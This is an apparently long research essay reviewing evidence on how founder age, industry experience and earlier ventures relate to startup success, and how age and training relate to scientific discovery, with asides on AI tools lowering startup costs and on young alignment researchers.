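There is a good argument that AI has made experience less of an advantage for founders. A 26-year-old who began building products on large language models in 2022 has been doing it for about as long as anyone, and an older competitor's habits may come from a time when software was slow and expensive to write. Building is also much cheaper now. Berge estimates that a company can perhaps do with $100,000 what used to take a few million. He thinks founders may also need contacts and industry knowledge less than they did, but says it is probably too soon to be sure.

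AI tools can also do some of the work of people a young founder couldn't afford to hire. In Antler's survey of 120 European founders in March 2026, 93% had used AI tools for specialist tasks they would otherwise have paid outsiders to do. In *From Dorm Rooms to Boardrooms*, Zhou and Cohen (2025), who work for the startup investor a16z, accept that most founders who raise large sums have been older and that this used to make sense, but argue that the present is an especially good time for young founders.

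Founders may also lose more by waiting when a field is moving fast. Liu Sizhe, an 18-year-old student in China whose company screens for early signs of Alzheimer's disease, told reporters that few opportunities might be left in a year or two.

Cheap tools also help older founders, and may leave experience as one of the few advantages a competitor can't buy. SignalFire argues that founders can't automate a workflow they have never seen. Liu himself spends about 70% of his time on compliance, finance and managing people. In the same article, a second-time founder in his thirties or younger says that student founders may see an opportunity but lack the technology, contacts, money and management experience to seize it. Low expects the advantage of youth to disappear as the technology matures.

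*How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) is the study closest to this question. It compares product categories on Product Hunt, a website for launching digital products, before and after AI coding tools became widely available. New launches rose 42% more in categories whose founders use generative AI heavily than in categories where they use it less. The effect was twice as large for founders without managerial experience as for those with it, and younger founders seemed to respond more than older ones. So AI appears to bring in younger and less experienced people.

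It is less clear how these founders fared afterwards. Cao and Bhatia found that AI made no difference on average to a company's chance of raising venture capital, but improved it when the main founder had a technical background. They measured technical background by whether the founder's last job was in computing or whether the founder had a degree in science or engineering, so a 24-year-old programmer would qualify. The result suggests that technical knowledge has become more valuable, but doesn't show that a long career has.

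Heller and Asam (2024; abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*) found that after the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, software startups raised their first funding about 20% sooner than comparable startups. Those whose founders had more technical or managerial experience gained most. A review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), contrasts this with Cao and Bhatia's result on launches. The two results are compatible if AI makes it easier for beginners to start companies and also makes experienced founders more productive once they have started. Both funding studies measure what investors chose, not whether the companies did well.

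Chinese company registrations show a similar split. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared small areas of the same city with and without earlier AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, the share of new firms whose founder had started another in the previous three years fell in the areas with patents, by only about 0.4 percentage points from an average of 27.5%. The share fell by 2.5 points among small firms, as first-time founders started more of them, and rose by 0.6 points among larger firms.

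*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds 20% more new startups in the American industries most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Founders in the exposed industries are more likely than before to have worked in jobs whose tasks people now do with AI, such as programming. These founders have relevant work experience, even if it is not management experience. The career data cover the founders of only about a third of the startups.

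A group's share of new entrants can rise while its share of the most successful falls. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) documents one such case in 160,143 launches on Product Hunt. By 2025, launches by people working alone had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams, yet teams had increased their share of the highest-ranked products. The ranking reflects users' votes on the day of launch, which is a weak measure of quality, and the study doesn't compare ages.

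If Antler's average reflects better odds for young founders, their share of the top companies has grown by more than their growing numbers explain. To test that, researchers would need to count every AI company by its founders' ages, including those that failed or never raised venture capital. They could then see whether young founders' success rates have risen relative to older founders' since 2022, and whether they have risen more in AI than in industries that AI has barely touched. Companies that started in 2023 will have five years of results in 2028. Sales would be a better measure of success than the number of employees, because Bena and colleagues estimate that new startups in industries exposed to AI now employ about 25% fewer people.

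Testing the claim about experience would also require comparing founders of the same age who have and haven't worked in the industry they are entering. If AI has made experience matter less, the gap between their success rates should have narrowed.

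## What experience in the industry and in earlier ventures adds

American tax records show where founders worked earlier, which makes part of that comparison possible for companies started before the AI boom. Azoulay and colleagues grouped about 2.5 million founders by how closely their earlier jobs matched the new company, then counted how many in each group had a company in the top 0.1% by growth.

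| Founder's earlier work | Share who reached the top 0.1% |
|---|---|
| None in the company's broad industry | 0.11% |
| At least three years in the broad industry | 0.22% |
| At least three years in a narrower industry | 0.24% |
| At least three years in the narrowest industry | 0.26% |

For a company that makes surgical instruments, the broad industry might be manufacturing, the narrower one medical equipment, and the narrowest surgical instruments. Even the lowest rate is slightly above 0.1%, probably because the table counts founders rather than companies, and the fastest-growing companies tend to have more founders.

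Of 10,000 founders with three years of experience in the same narrowly defined industry, 26 would reach the top, compared with 11 of 10,000 founders new to the industry. The experienced founders were 2.4 times as likely to succeed by this standard, a bigger ratio than the one between founders of 50 and founders of 30. A funder choosing between two otherwise similar applicants has good reason to prefer the one who knows the industry, but should still expect that founder to fall short of this standard.

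Founders with experience in the broad industry succeed twice as often as those with none, and a closer match raises the rate only a little more, from 0.22% to 0.26%. Perhaps much of what helps a founder is general knowledge of how companies in a sector work, or perhaps the group with no experience does badly because it includes people who had hardly worked anywhere. The groups also overlap, which hides part of the value of a close match. Anyone with three years in surgical instruments also has three years in manufacturing, so the 0.22% group includes the founders in the 0.26% group. If they made up half of that larger group, the other half would have had a success rate of only 0.18%.

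A 26-year-old who took a job in the industry at 22 or 23 can meet the three-year requirement, while a 45-year-old who spent her career in another industry would not. But the experienced group also includes people with ten or twenty years in the industry, and the figures don't show how much of the group's success is theirs. The 26-year-old already has most of the benefit if it comes mainly in the first three years, but her chances are closer to a newcomer's if it builds up slowly.

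Experienced founders are probably older as well, so age may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. 50-year-old founders were only 1.8 times as likely as 30-year-old founders to reach the top, so the experienced group would have to be more than twenty years older on average for age alone to produce a ratio of 2.4. It is more plausible that older founders do better partly because more of them know the industry.

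### What a former employer passes on

An employee who leaves to start a company in the same industry can bring useful knowledge and contacts. She may know how to make the product, how to get it approved by regulators, and which customers dislike what they can buy now. She has colleagues she could hire and suppliers who already know her. She has also watched a working company plan a project, set a budget and decide when to give up.

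Many founders of Inc. 500 companies got their business idea while working for their previous employer. Bhide reported this in 2000, according to *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010). The Inc. 500 is a magazine's list of fast-growing private American firms. Because it contains only successes, it can't show that ideas from a previous job work out more often than other ideas.

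Economists call a company a spinout if its founders used to work for an established firm in the same industry. Chatterji studied founders in the medical device industry in 2009. As Gompers and colleagues summarise his results, those who had worked for prominent companies tended to do better than others on several measures, including how highly investors valued their companies and how quickly they raised their first money and got a product approved.

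The approval times are the most informative of these measures. A well-known employer on a founder's CV may impress investors whether or not she learned anything there, which could explain the higher valuations and quicker funding. Regulators have less reason to care where she worked, so if they approve her product sooner, she probably knows something about designing devices, running trials or preparing an application that other founders still have to learn.

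Even so, prominent companies may hire the best engineers, who might have won approval quickly after working anywhere. Chatterji also compares founders within one industry, many of whom presumably had some experience in it, so the result is more informative about the value of a good employer than about the value of experience. The value of a good employer may be more useful to know for someone in her early twenties who plans to found something later, since she can choose where to work more easily than she can gain experience faster.

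Some kinds of experience matter more to a founder than others, and some take longer to acquire. An engineer can learn how a device works in a year or two, but may need much longer to take one from design to approval. A researcher might learn to run good experiments within three years without ever seeing a colleague raise money, hire someone or shut down a failing project.

### Years worked and knowledge gained

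Most studies measure experience in years because years are easy to count. Two people can learn very different amounts from the same time in the same job, so years of experience are only an indirect measure of what a founder knows.

In *Human capital and entrepreneurial success*, Unger, Rauch and colleagues (2011) combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Economists use "human capital" for the skills and knowledge people acquire through schooling, work and other experience. Unger and colleagues distinguished investments in human capital, such as years of education or employment, from the knowledge and skills that result. They also distinguished experience related to the tasks of running the particular business, such as earlier work in the industry, from unrelated experience, such as general schooling.

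They combined 70 samples with 24,733 business owners in all. After statistical corrections, they found these correlations with success:

| Measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Human capital of every kind | 0.098 |
| Human capital of every kind, young businesses only | 0.140 |
| Knowledge and skills the owner actually has | 0.204 |

A correlation of 0.098 is small. If human capital and success both follow a bell curve, an owner in the top half for human capital has about a 53% chance of being in the top half for success, compared with about 47% for an owner in the bottom half. For knowledge and skills, the figures are about 57% and 43%. Both links are stronger than the correlation of 0.02 that Zhao and his co-authors found between age and success.

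Human capital also predicted success better when it related to the owner's tasks. Unger and colleagues explain this with an old finding from the psychology of learning, that people apply what they know more easily in situations similar to the one where they learned it. Unger and colleagues expected human capital to matter most in young businesses, whose owners meet most problems for the first time and lack the routines that older businesses can rely on.

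The overall figure of 0.098 is weak evidence about industry experience in particular. The samples include 69 measurements of education, 31 of earlier startups and only 22 of industry experience, and they range from Canadian biotechnology companies to farms in India. Most of the relevant research is also missing from the average, because 123 of the 188 relevant studies didn't report the statistics Unger and colleagues needed, and writing to the researchers produced usable data for only nine more. Nobody knows whether the missing studies would raise or lower the average. Unger and colleagues did leave out studies that reported only their statistically significant results, because including them would have inflated the average.

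The result for knowledge and skills has a different weakness. People learn by running a business, so owners may know more because their firms survived. Some of the samples covered firms old enough for this to matter. One that measured what owners knew covered Finnish electronics firms with an average age of nearly 15 years, and another covered Canadian technology firms with an average age of 13. The correlation of 0.204 therefore probably overstates how well a funder could predict success from what founders know when they start.

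Unger and colleagues sensibly advise lenders and investors to judge what a founder knows about the task and not to rely on past experience alone. A funder with a 26-year-old applicant could ask her how she would choose between two research directions, or what she would do if her first hire worked out badly. A good answer, even from someone with three years' experience, is better evidence of what a founder knows than ten years' experience listed on a CV.

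A later meta-analysis, *Relationship Between Human Capital, New Venture Ideas, and Opportunity Beliefs* (Canavati, 2021), examined how people come up with ideas for new ventures. Education, general work experience, and experience in the industry or in earlier startups all helped. This supports the view that experience helps founders find opportunities, but it doesn't show that experience makes their ventures more likely to succeed.

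### Whether success repeats

Starting a company may be the best way to learn how to start one. Gompers and colleagues looked for evidence of this among 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies backed by venture capital. Nearly all the companies first received venture capital between the mid-1980s and 2000. Of the founders, 708 were serial founders, who had started at least two companies in the data. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007.

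Companies run by serial founders were on average 20 months old at their first funding round, compared with 37 months for companies with first-time founders, and more of them were still developing a product. Gompers and colleagues therefore estimated each group's chance of success while holding constant the company's age, stage, industry, location and starting year, and the investor's experience. They did this for founders and then for companies, where one founder with a record was enough to put the company in the group with that record. In a further version, they compared each company only with others backed by the same investor.

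| Founder's record | Counting founders | Counting companies | Counting companies with the same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First venture | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Earlier venture failed | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Earlier venture succeeded | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |

Many people still quote an earlier draft's lower figures of 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who had failed. Lerner (2010) repeated them when he summarised his research with Gompers and others in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*.

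Gompers and colleagues found that founders who had already succeeded were clearly more likely to succeed again, while those who had failed did about as well as beginners. This suggests that founding one company is not enough to make someone better at it. They conclude that skill probably matters more than experience itself.

The evidence that founders learn nothing from failure is weaker than it looks. Founders who had failed before were 0.9 percentage points more likely to succeed than first-time founders, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. A failed venture could therefore have raised a founder's chances by as much as 4 points, a fifth of a beginner's chance, or lowered them slightly. When Gompers and colleagues counted companies rather than founders, companies whose founder had failed before were about 4 points more likely to succeed, a statistically significant difference.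 It shrank to about 1 point among companies with the same investor, so it may have come from the investors who backed such founders.

The study also defines failure broadly, so a founder whose company was still in business in 2007, or who had sold it for $40 million, counts as having failed. Gompers and colleagues found similar results when they also counted sales for more than $50 million as successes, but the results would probably differ if the failed group contained only founders whose companies had collapsed.

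The comparison leaves out most founders who failed. The paper's figures imply that about 6,500 of the 8,753 founders failed the first time, and that only about 450 of these, or 7%, had founded another venture-backed company by 2000, compared with about 12% of those who succeeded the first time. Some of the other failed founders may have started companies later or without venture capital. The 7% had persuaded an investor to back them after a failure, so they were probably more capable than the rest or had failed for reasons that weren't their fault. If even this group did only slightly better than beginners, an ordinary founder can't count on a failed first company to improve her chances with the next.

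Investors' standards may also explain why the two groups did equally well, just as an incubator's admissions process can hide the value of experience. Founders with a previous success did better, which suggests that many of them easily exceeded those standards.

Companies with at least one previously successful founder had a predicted success rate of 30.7%, compared with 17.1% for companies with only first-time founders. A young founder might therefore gain a good deal from a co-founder who has succeeded before. The difference overstates what a typical beginner would gain, though, because successful founders can choose whom they work with and presumably choose partners and ideas that already look promising.

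### Timing, reputation and skill

To find out what successful founders are good at, Gompers and colleagues split each founder's first result into two parts. One is timing, measured by the success rate of all companies in the same industry that started in the same year. The other is management, measured by how far the founder's own result was above or below that rate:

management = own result (1 for success, 0 for failure) − success rate for that industry and year

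Computer companies show how this works. Of those founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The four possible results give these scores:

| Computer company founded in | Result | Timing | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Went public | 0.52 | +0.48 |
| 1983 | Did not | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 1985 | Went public | 0.18 | +0.82 |
| 1985 | Did not | 0.18 | −0.18 |

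The timing score of a founder's first company was the best predictor of success in the next one. Founders who had picked a good industry and year were also more likely to pick a good one again, even after Gompers and colleagues allowed for some industries generally doing better than others. They found no sign that this was because successful founders had become rich and could afford to wait for the right moment.

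The gap between 1983 and 1985 is 34 percentage points, compared with about 9 points between first-time founders and those with a previous success. If other fields have good and bad years like these, a founder who waits two years to gain experience could lose more by starting in a worse year than she gains from the experience. She could also happen to start in a better year, and few people in 1983 can have known that 1985 would be so much worse.

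Success can repeat for reasons other than skill. Suppose a founder's first company succeeded by luck. Good engineers may still want to join her second one, and customers may trust it to survive long enough to support its products. Each is also more willing to commit if they expect the others to. Her second company then has a better chance of success, even though she is no better at running it.

Gompers and colleagues found some evidence that a founder's reputation helps their next company. Founders who had timed their first company well, by choosing a good industry and year, went on to outperform other companies in the same industry and year with their second. The researchers think a record of good timing attracts better employees, customers and partners, which then improves the next company's results. If good timing and good management simply went together, founders who had outperformed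 their competitors the first time would also have been more likely to choose a good industry and year the second time, but they weren't. The researchers believe that reputation adds to real differences in skill.

First-time founders and founders who had failed before succeeded more often when a highly experienced venture capital firm backed them, but the firm's experience made almost no difference for founders who had already succeeded. First-time founders had a 20.9% chance of success with a highly experienced firm and 14.3% with a less experienced one. The figures were 25.9% and 17.7% for founders who had failed before, and 32.2% and 31.6% for those who had succeeded. Experienced investors may be better at picking first-time founders, or they may give them advice and introductions that successful founders already have. The study can't separate these two effects. If the help is useful, a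 first-time founder can make up for some of her inexperience through her investors.

Founders who have already taken a company public may also succeed again because investors know more about them and so choose better among them. Gompers and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they looked at founders who had started their second company within three years of the first, when investors had had little time to learn about them, and found that earlier success still helped. Second, they accounted for whether an investor in the first company had backed the second, as happened for about 23% of later companies. Those investors did choose somewhat better, but the advantage of earlier success remained.

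### Comparing founders with themselves

Gompers and colleagues mostly compare different people, so a founder's natural ability could explain much of what they found. An economist can remove fixed differences in ability by comparing each founder's later companies with her own earlier ones. In a simplified form, the calculation looks like this:

result of a company = founder's fixed ability + gain from each earlier company × number of earlier companies + luck

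Subtracting a founder's first result from her second removes the effect of fixed ability, which is the same in both. The remainder is the gain from having founded one more company, plus the difference in luck.

Lafontaine and Shaw (2016), in *Serial Entrepreneurship*, studied every business that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011 to sell retail goods and services. Serial founders ran 25.6% of these businesses. Owners who had run a business before kept the next one open longer. Comparing businesses run by the same owner suggested that these owners had learned from experience and weren't just more able from the start.

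Staying open is a much more modest goal for a shop than reaching the top 0.1%, but most shops don't achieve even that. About 2.5 million opened in those years and 2.2 million closed, and half lasted no more than two years, according to Stanford GSB (2014). Shaw stressed that failure "remains common even for those businesses that are led by serial entrepreneurs." With so many closures, much of the experience that helped these owners must have come from shops that later shut. The Texas results are therefore more encouraging about failed ventures than those of Gompers and colleagues, although owners may close shops for reasons other than failure, such as retirement or a better offer.

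One possible reason for the difference is that a shopkeeper's second shop is usually much like her first, so she can reuse what she learned about how much stock to order and what rent she can afford. A venture-backed founder's second product may have different customers and different technical problems. A research organisation is probably somewhere in between. Its founder could reuse much of what she learned about hiring, budgets and grant applications, but she may learn little from a failed research direction about which one to try next.

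Comparing a founder's later ventures with their earlier ones can still mislead, because luck affects who tries again. Suppose nobody learns anything, and by luck half of all shops last one year and half last three. If only the owners whose first shop lasted one year open another, the average will rise from one year to two, and they will seem to have learned a lot. If only those whose first shop lasted three years do so, the average will fall from three years to two, and experience will seem harmful.

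The venture-backed founders show the second pattern. Serial founders succeeded with 36.7% of their first companies but only 29.1% of their later ones, before any adjustment. People who succeeded were more likely to found another company, so serial founders' first companies had more good luck than average. The later companies also started in different years and at an earlier stage of development. The drop therefore probably doesn't mean that the founders got worse.

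This makes the rise in sales between Danish founders' first and second firms more impressive. Most of those founders still had their first firm running, so they had probably been somewhat lucky with it, and luck alone should have made their second firms look worse. Something about these founders or their circumstances must have improved.

Serial founders may do better for reasons other than what they have learned. *The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs* (Shaw and Sørensen, 2017) compared serial founders in Denmark with people who started only one firm. Serial founders had 67% higher sales, but they also started with more capital and staff. After Shaw and Sørensen adjusted for these differences, serial founders were 39% more productive. Those who ran several firms at the same time did best. They could use profits from one firm to fund another, or sell to the same customers. Someone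 whose first firm had closed would have none of these advantages, even if she had learned just as much.

### Learning or ability

Azoulay and colleagues found that founders with experience in the industry succeeded twice as often as those without it. But this compares different people, who may have differed in ability long before they founded anything. Researchers can't compare a founder's companies before and after a job she held before her first company, because she had no company before the job.

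Azoulay and colleagues also found that founders who had earned high wages in earlier jobs were more likely to succeed. Employers tend to pay able people more. If able people also stay longer in one industry because they keep getting promoted, founders with industry experience would do better even if they had learned nothing from the work.

Comparing founders who earned the same wages but had different amounts of industry experience helps control for ability, but it can understate the value of experience, because people earn more as they gain experience. Suppose that two founders each earned $150,000, one after ten years in the industry and the other after two years in an unrelated one. The second may be exceptionally able, since she reached the same pay so much sooner. If the two then do equally well, an analyst might conclude that industry experience adds nothing, when in fact it made up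 for the first founder's lower ability.

High wages may also help for reasons unrelated to ability or knowledge. Well-paid employees have more savings, and they may wait for a stronger idea because they give up more by leaving. A grant that covers a 26-year-old's salary reduces her need for savings, but it does not give her the same reason to wait for a stronger idea.

Personality is another lasting difference that wages measure badly. In *The Science of Startups*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) used Twitter posts to estimate the personalities of startup founders. A computer model correctly distinguished successful founders from successful employees 82.5% of the time, and a liking for variety and new things was the trait that most set founders apart. If people with this trait change jobs often, they may have less experience in any one industry but be better suited to founding a company,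 which would make experience look less valuable than it is.

But that comparison was between founders and employees, and it counted founders as successful if they had raised more than $100,000 from venture capitalists. It shows that founders differ from employees, but gives little evidence about which founders do well. In a separate analysis, McCarthy and colleagues found links between founders' personalities and whether their companies were acquired, acquired another company or went public. They inferred personality from public posts, so some of the traits may be a result of success, since people whose companies are doing well may sound more confident and less modest online.

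Comparisons between the same owner's earlier and later ventures come closest to isolating the effect of founding experience. They remove lasting differences in ability and personality, but not changes in money, contacts, reputation or the economy between ventures. A founder who wants to know whether a first company would help with a second may not care whether the help comes from what she learned or whom she met. The source of the help matters more to someone founding a nonprofit, because she won't have profits from a first organisation to put into a second.

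The Chatterji result on product approval is useful evidence about industry experience because reputation influences approval less than it influences funding. A better test would use workers whose experience was cut short by chance, for example because their employer closed a whole site. If people who had worked there for three years went on to found better companies than similar people who had only just joined, differences in ability would be a less likely explanation. However, the longer-serving workers would also have had more time to save money and meet people, and losing a job might push some people to found companies they otherwise wouldn't have.

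Comparing serial founders who change industries with those who stay is another way to test whether founders learn mainly how to run a company or mainly about an industry. About 61% of the second companies that Gompers and colleagues studied were in the same industry as the first. If founders learn mainly about an industry, only those who stayed should do better with their second company, whereas general lessons about running a company should help both groups. But founders choose whether to move, and some may do better after moving because their first company taught them that they were in the wrong industry.

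## Age, seniority and independence in scientific research

The founder of a research organisation has to be good at doing research and at directing other people's. Studies of startups can't separate these two abilities, because a company's growth depends on both. Scientific records make them easier to separate. A 26-year-old who is ready to make an important discovery may not be ready to run a group, and she doesn't need her own organisation to make the discovery.

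### How old scientists are when they make great discoveries

In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Benjamin Jones, who later worked on the census study of founders, examined 544 winners of Nobel Prizes in the sciences and economics and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. He recorded how old they were when they did the work, not when they won the prize.

About 42% of great scientists were in their thirties when they made their major contributions, 30% were in their forties, 14% were over 50 and roughly 14% were under 30. Only 7% were 26 or younger, as Einstein and Dirac were.

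These shares partly reflect how many people of each age there were, so Jones used American census data to correct for this and estimate how a person's relative chance of making a great discovery varies with age. He assumed that this chance rises as people finish their training and falls late in life, and he let the timing of both changes shift over the century.

Jones found that great American innovators began their active careers at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. Their potential to innovate peaked at around 30 at the start of the century and nearly 40 at the end. They did not make up for the late start later in life, and Jones estimates that their lifetime potential fell by 30%. After adjusting for field and country of birth, he found that the average age at a great achievement rose by about eight years. He attributes five of those years to changes in when people are productive and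 three to an ageing population.

### More to learn first

Jones thinks innovators start later because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. If a chemist needs to know A, B and C to discover D, her successors may have to learn all four before they can discover anything else.

Nobel winners' age at their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. That fits the explanation, but degrees could also have become longer for no good reason. As a better test, Jones used the world wars, comparing future laureates who had finished a first degree but not a doctorate when a war broke out with laureates who weren't at that stage. Both wars delayed doctorates by about two years. The Second World War also delayed great discoveries by two to three years, but the First had little effect on the age of discovery. People who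 lived through either war in their early twenties were much less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, even though the war had ended by then.

This evidence helps separate age from experience. Scientists who lost two years to a war seem to have needed to make up the training they had missed before they could make great discoveries. If getting older were enough, they would have been ready at the usual age. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because war also disrupted laboratories and lives in other ways, and few laureates can have been between degrees when one broke out.

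 The practical lesson is that a 26-year-old who waits until 33 should gain from those years only if she spends them learning something relevant.

Jones also looked for signs that the distance to the frontier of knowledge had grown. He treats training time as the product of that distance and the breadth of the area a person masters:

training time = breadth × distance to the frontier

If people train for longer and still end up more specialised, the amount they must learn to reach the frontier of their field must have grown. Suppose training rises from six years to eight while each person's area shrinks by a fifth. Mastering the original area would now take ten years (8 ÷ 0.8). American patents from 1975 to 2000 show both changes. Inventors' age at their first patent rose at a rate of six years per century, and they became less likely to switch technical areas between patents. They also worked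 in larger teams, which let specialists combine their knowledge. A young founder can likewise hire people who know what she doesn't, but she has to direct experts in subjects she hasn't mastered.

Longer training has a cost, which Jones sets out as a choice between learning now and producing now. If ability doesn't change with age, a simple version is:

lifetime output = output per year after training × years left to work

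Another year of training raises a researcher's output in later years but leaves her one fewer year to work. A 26-year-old with 39 working years ahead gains from the training if it raises her later output by more than about 2.6% (39 ÷ 38). If she thinks only the next five years matter, it has to raise her output by more than 25% (5 ÷ 4). Two alignment researchers who agree about the value of experience could therefore disagree about whether to train for another year, because they expect different amounts of time to remain. The calculation assumes that people produce nothing while they train. A junior researcher in a good team publishes as she learns, so she gives up less than a full year of output.

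### Why a scientist's best paper can come at any time

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) reconstructed thousands of careers in seven disciplines and identified each scientist's most-cited paper, counting citations in the ten years after publication. That paper was equally likely to be the scientist's first, last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

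The two findings are compatible because one concerns the order of a scientist's papers and the other concerns age. If a scientist publishes 10 papers in her twenties, 40 in her thirties, 30 in her forties and 20 later, and each is equally likely to be her best, there is a 10% chance that her best paper comes in her twenties and a 40% chance that it comes in her thirties. If longer training delays her first paper, it will probably delay her best one too.

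Sinatra and colleagues found that most scientists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first. When they shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers without changing the publication dates, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same. The number of papers a scientist published each year was therefore enough to explain when the most-cited one appeared.

They describe a paper's impact with a short equation:

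impact = Q × p

Q is a scientist's ability to turn a project into an influential paper, and p is the project's luck. Q varies between scientists but stays about the same throughout a career. If that is right, experience may help a researcher produce more papers but doesn't make each one more likely to be important, which is one reason to let young researchers choose their own projects.

However, many young scientists write their first papers with a supervisor who chose the problem, so those papers partly reflect the supervisor's ability. Sinatra and colleagues got the same result when they used only single-author papers. This answers only part of the objection, because a student can still get a good idea from a supervisor whose name isn't on the paper.

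Their estimates also suggest that a short publication record is a poor guide to ability. On a logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and Q a variance of 0.21, so differences between scientists account for only about 18% of the variation in the impact of single papers. Averaging over several papers reduces the role of luck:

share due to the scientist = (0.21 × number of papers) ÷ (0.21 × number of papers + 0.93)

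The share is about 40% for three papers and 82% for twenty. A funder who judges a 26-year-old by three papers is relying heavily on luck, and those papers don't have ten-year citation counts yet. An older applicant may be no better, but her longer record makes her ability easier to judge.

### Nobel laureates and ordinary scientists

Nobel laureates are a partial exception to the random order. Li, Yin and colleagues (*Scientific elite revisited*, 2020) traced the careers of 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine and found that their prize-winning papers tended to come early in their sequence of publications.

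Nobel Prize data probably exaggerate how young great scientists are when they do their best work. This may be because the science prizes are not awarded posthumously. Laureates waited an average of about 17 years after doing the work, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, so a scientist who makes a discovery at 70 may not live to receive the prize. When Li and colleagues set the prize-winning papers aside, each laureate's three most-cited remaining papers were equally likely to appear anywhere in their sequence of publications.

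Li and colleagues found that future Nobel laureates stood out early. In the first five years after their first paper, they published almost twice as many papers as a comparison group from the same disciplines and starting years, and published papers in the top 1% by citations at more than six times the group's rate. A large gap remained after the study excluded laureates who had published their prize-winning work by then. A strong early record can therefore tell a funder something, despite the luck involved. But the study started from people who had won, and most people with strong early records never win a Nobel Prize.

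High-impact papers also tend to cluster in "hot streaks". Li and colleagues found that laureates had about two on average, typically lasting around five years each, while ordinary scientists usually have one, lasting under four years. A streak can begin at any point in a career. A run of good papers may help a researcher raise money to found an organisation, but she could then spend much of the remaining streak on hiring and budgets.

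There is also evidence that ordinary biomedical scientists do their most original work early. The Scientist's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds* reports this finding by the economist Bruce Weinberg and his co-authors. Clancy's *Age and the impact of innovations* describes what appears to be the same study, in which Yu and co-authors analysed about 7 million articles from 1980 to 2009. They didn't know the authors' ages, so they used the number of years since each author's first publication.

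A scientist who peaks early by that measure need not be young. Someone who first publishes at 28 and peaks five years later is 33 at the peak, which is compatible with Jones's results. An early peak is harder to reconcile with the claim that Q never changes. Scientists who publish little of note may leave research, so the older ones who remain are probably abler than average. If so, a simple comparison of young and old scientists would understate any decline with age.

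### Do new fields favour the young?

Alignment research is a young field, and many believe that young people and outsiders create new fields because they have less to lose and less to unlearn. Physics in the 1920s is the best-known case. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he developed his version of quantum mechanics, and Paul Dirac joked in verse that a physicist past thirty was better off dead.

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, tested how typical this was, using 525 Nobel laureates. Among physicists, the share who had done their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in about 1923. The share who had done it by 40 peaked at 78% in about 1934 and fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no similar surge of young discoverers, so something about physics was probably responsible. Over the whole century, the average age rose in all three fields:

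| Field | Mean age for work before 1905 | Mean age for work after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

Physicists were once among the youngest scientists to make great discoveries and later became the oldest, so physics is not naturally a young person's subject. Changes over time explained five times as much of the variation in age at discovery as differences between fields did, but still only about 12% of it. Scientists of very different ages made great discoveries in every period.

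Jones and Weinberg suggest that quantum mechanics may have suited the young because much of the work was theoretical and because older knowledge had become less useful. Theorists were about 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they made their discoveries. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but four years later this hardly seemed to matter. Leading physics papers of the period also cited unusually recent work. Physicists who were already active changed their citations in the same way, so the shift wasn't only due to young people entering the field.

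Theory can't be the whole explanation, because the shift towards younger discoverers also appears among experimenters. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified the cause, but their results suggest that a new field favours the young when it makes old knowledge obsolete, not simply because it is new. Few people have long experience of alignment research itself, but an older researcher may still know useful things about machine learning, statistics or running experiments.

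Newcomers to a field aren't always young. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research areas in the life sciences after 452 eminent scientists died while still active, comparing them with similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. Pierre Azoulay also led the census study of founders.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the scientist's area, while other researchers published 8.6% more. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They came mostly from people who had previously worked on other subjects and were "not necessarily novice scientists". About half of the papers by non-collaborators had authors with no earlier work in the area, and only another 1.24% came from people publishing for the first time.

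That last figure probably understates the contribution of young researchers. Azoulay and colleagues measured experience only for authors they could find on a list of medical school faculty, which would exclude most students. When a paper had several such authors, they used the one with the most previous work in the area. A student's idea could therefore count as her professor's work. The study is good evidence that outsiders can renew a field, but much weaker evidence about their age.

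Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away from the eminent scientists' fields because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The eminent scientists don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

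Some founders of other technical fields were established researchers, while others were students or very young. Martin Hellman was a professor at Stanford when he and Whitfield Diffie introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ralph Merkle, who had similar ideas, was a student. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both helped found the theory of computation, Church as a professor at Princeton and Turing in his early twenties. Andrey Kolmogorov was one of the Soviet Union's leading mathematicians when he developed algorithmic information theory, which measures how far a computer program can compress information. Gregory Chaitin arrived at similar ideas when he was very young.

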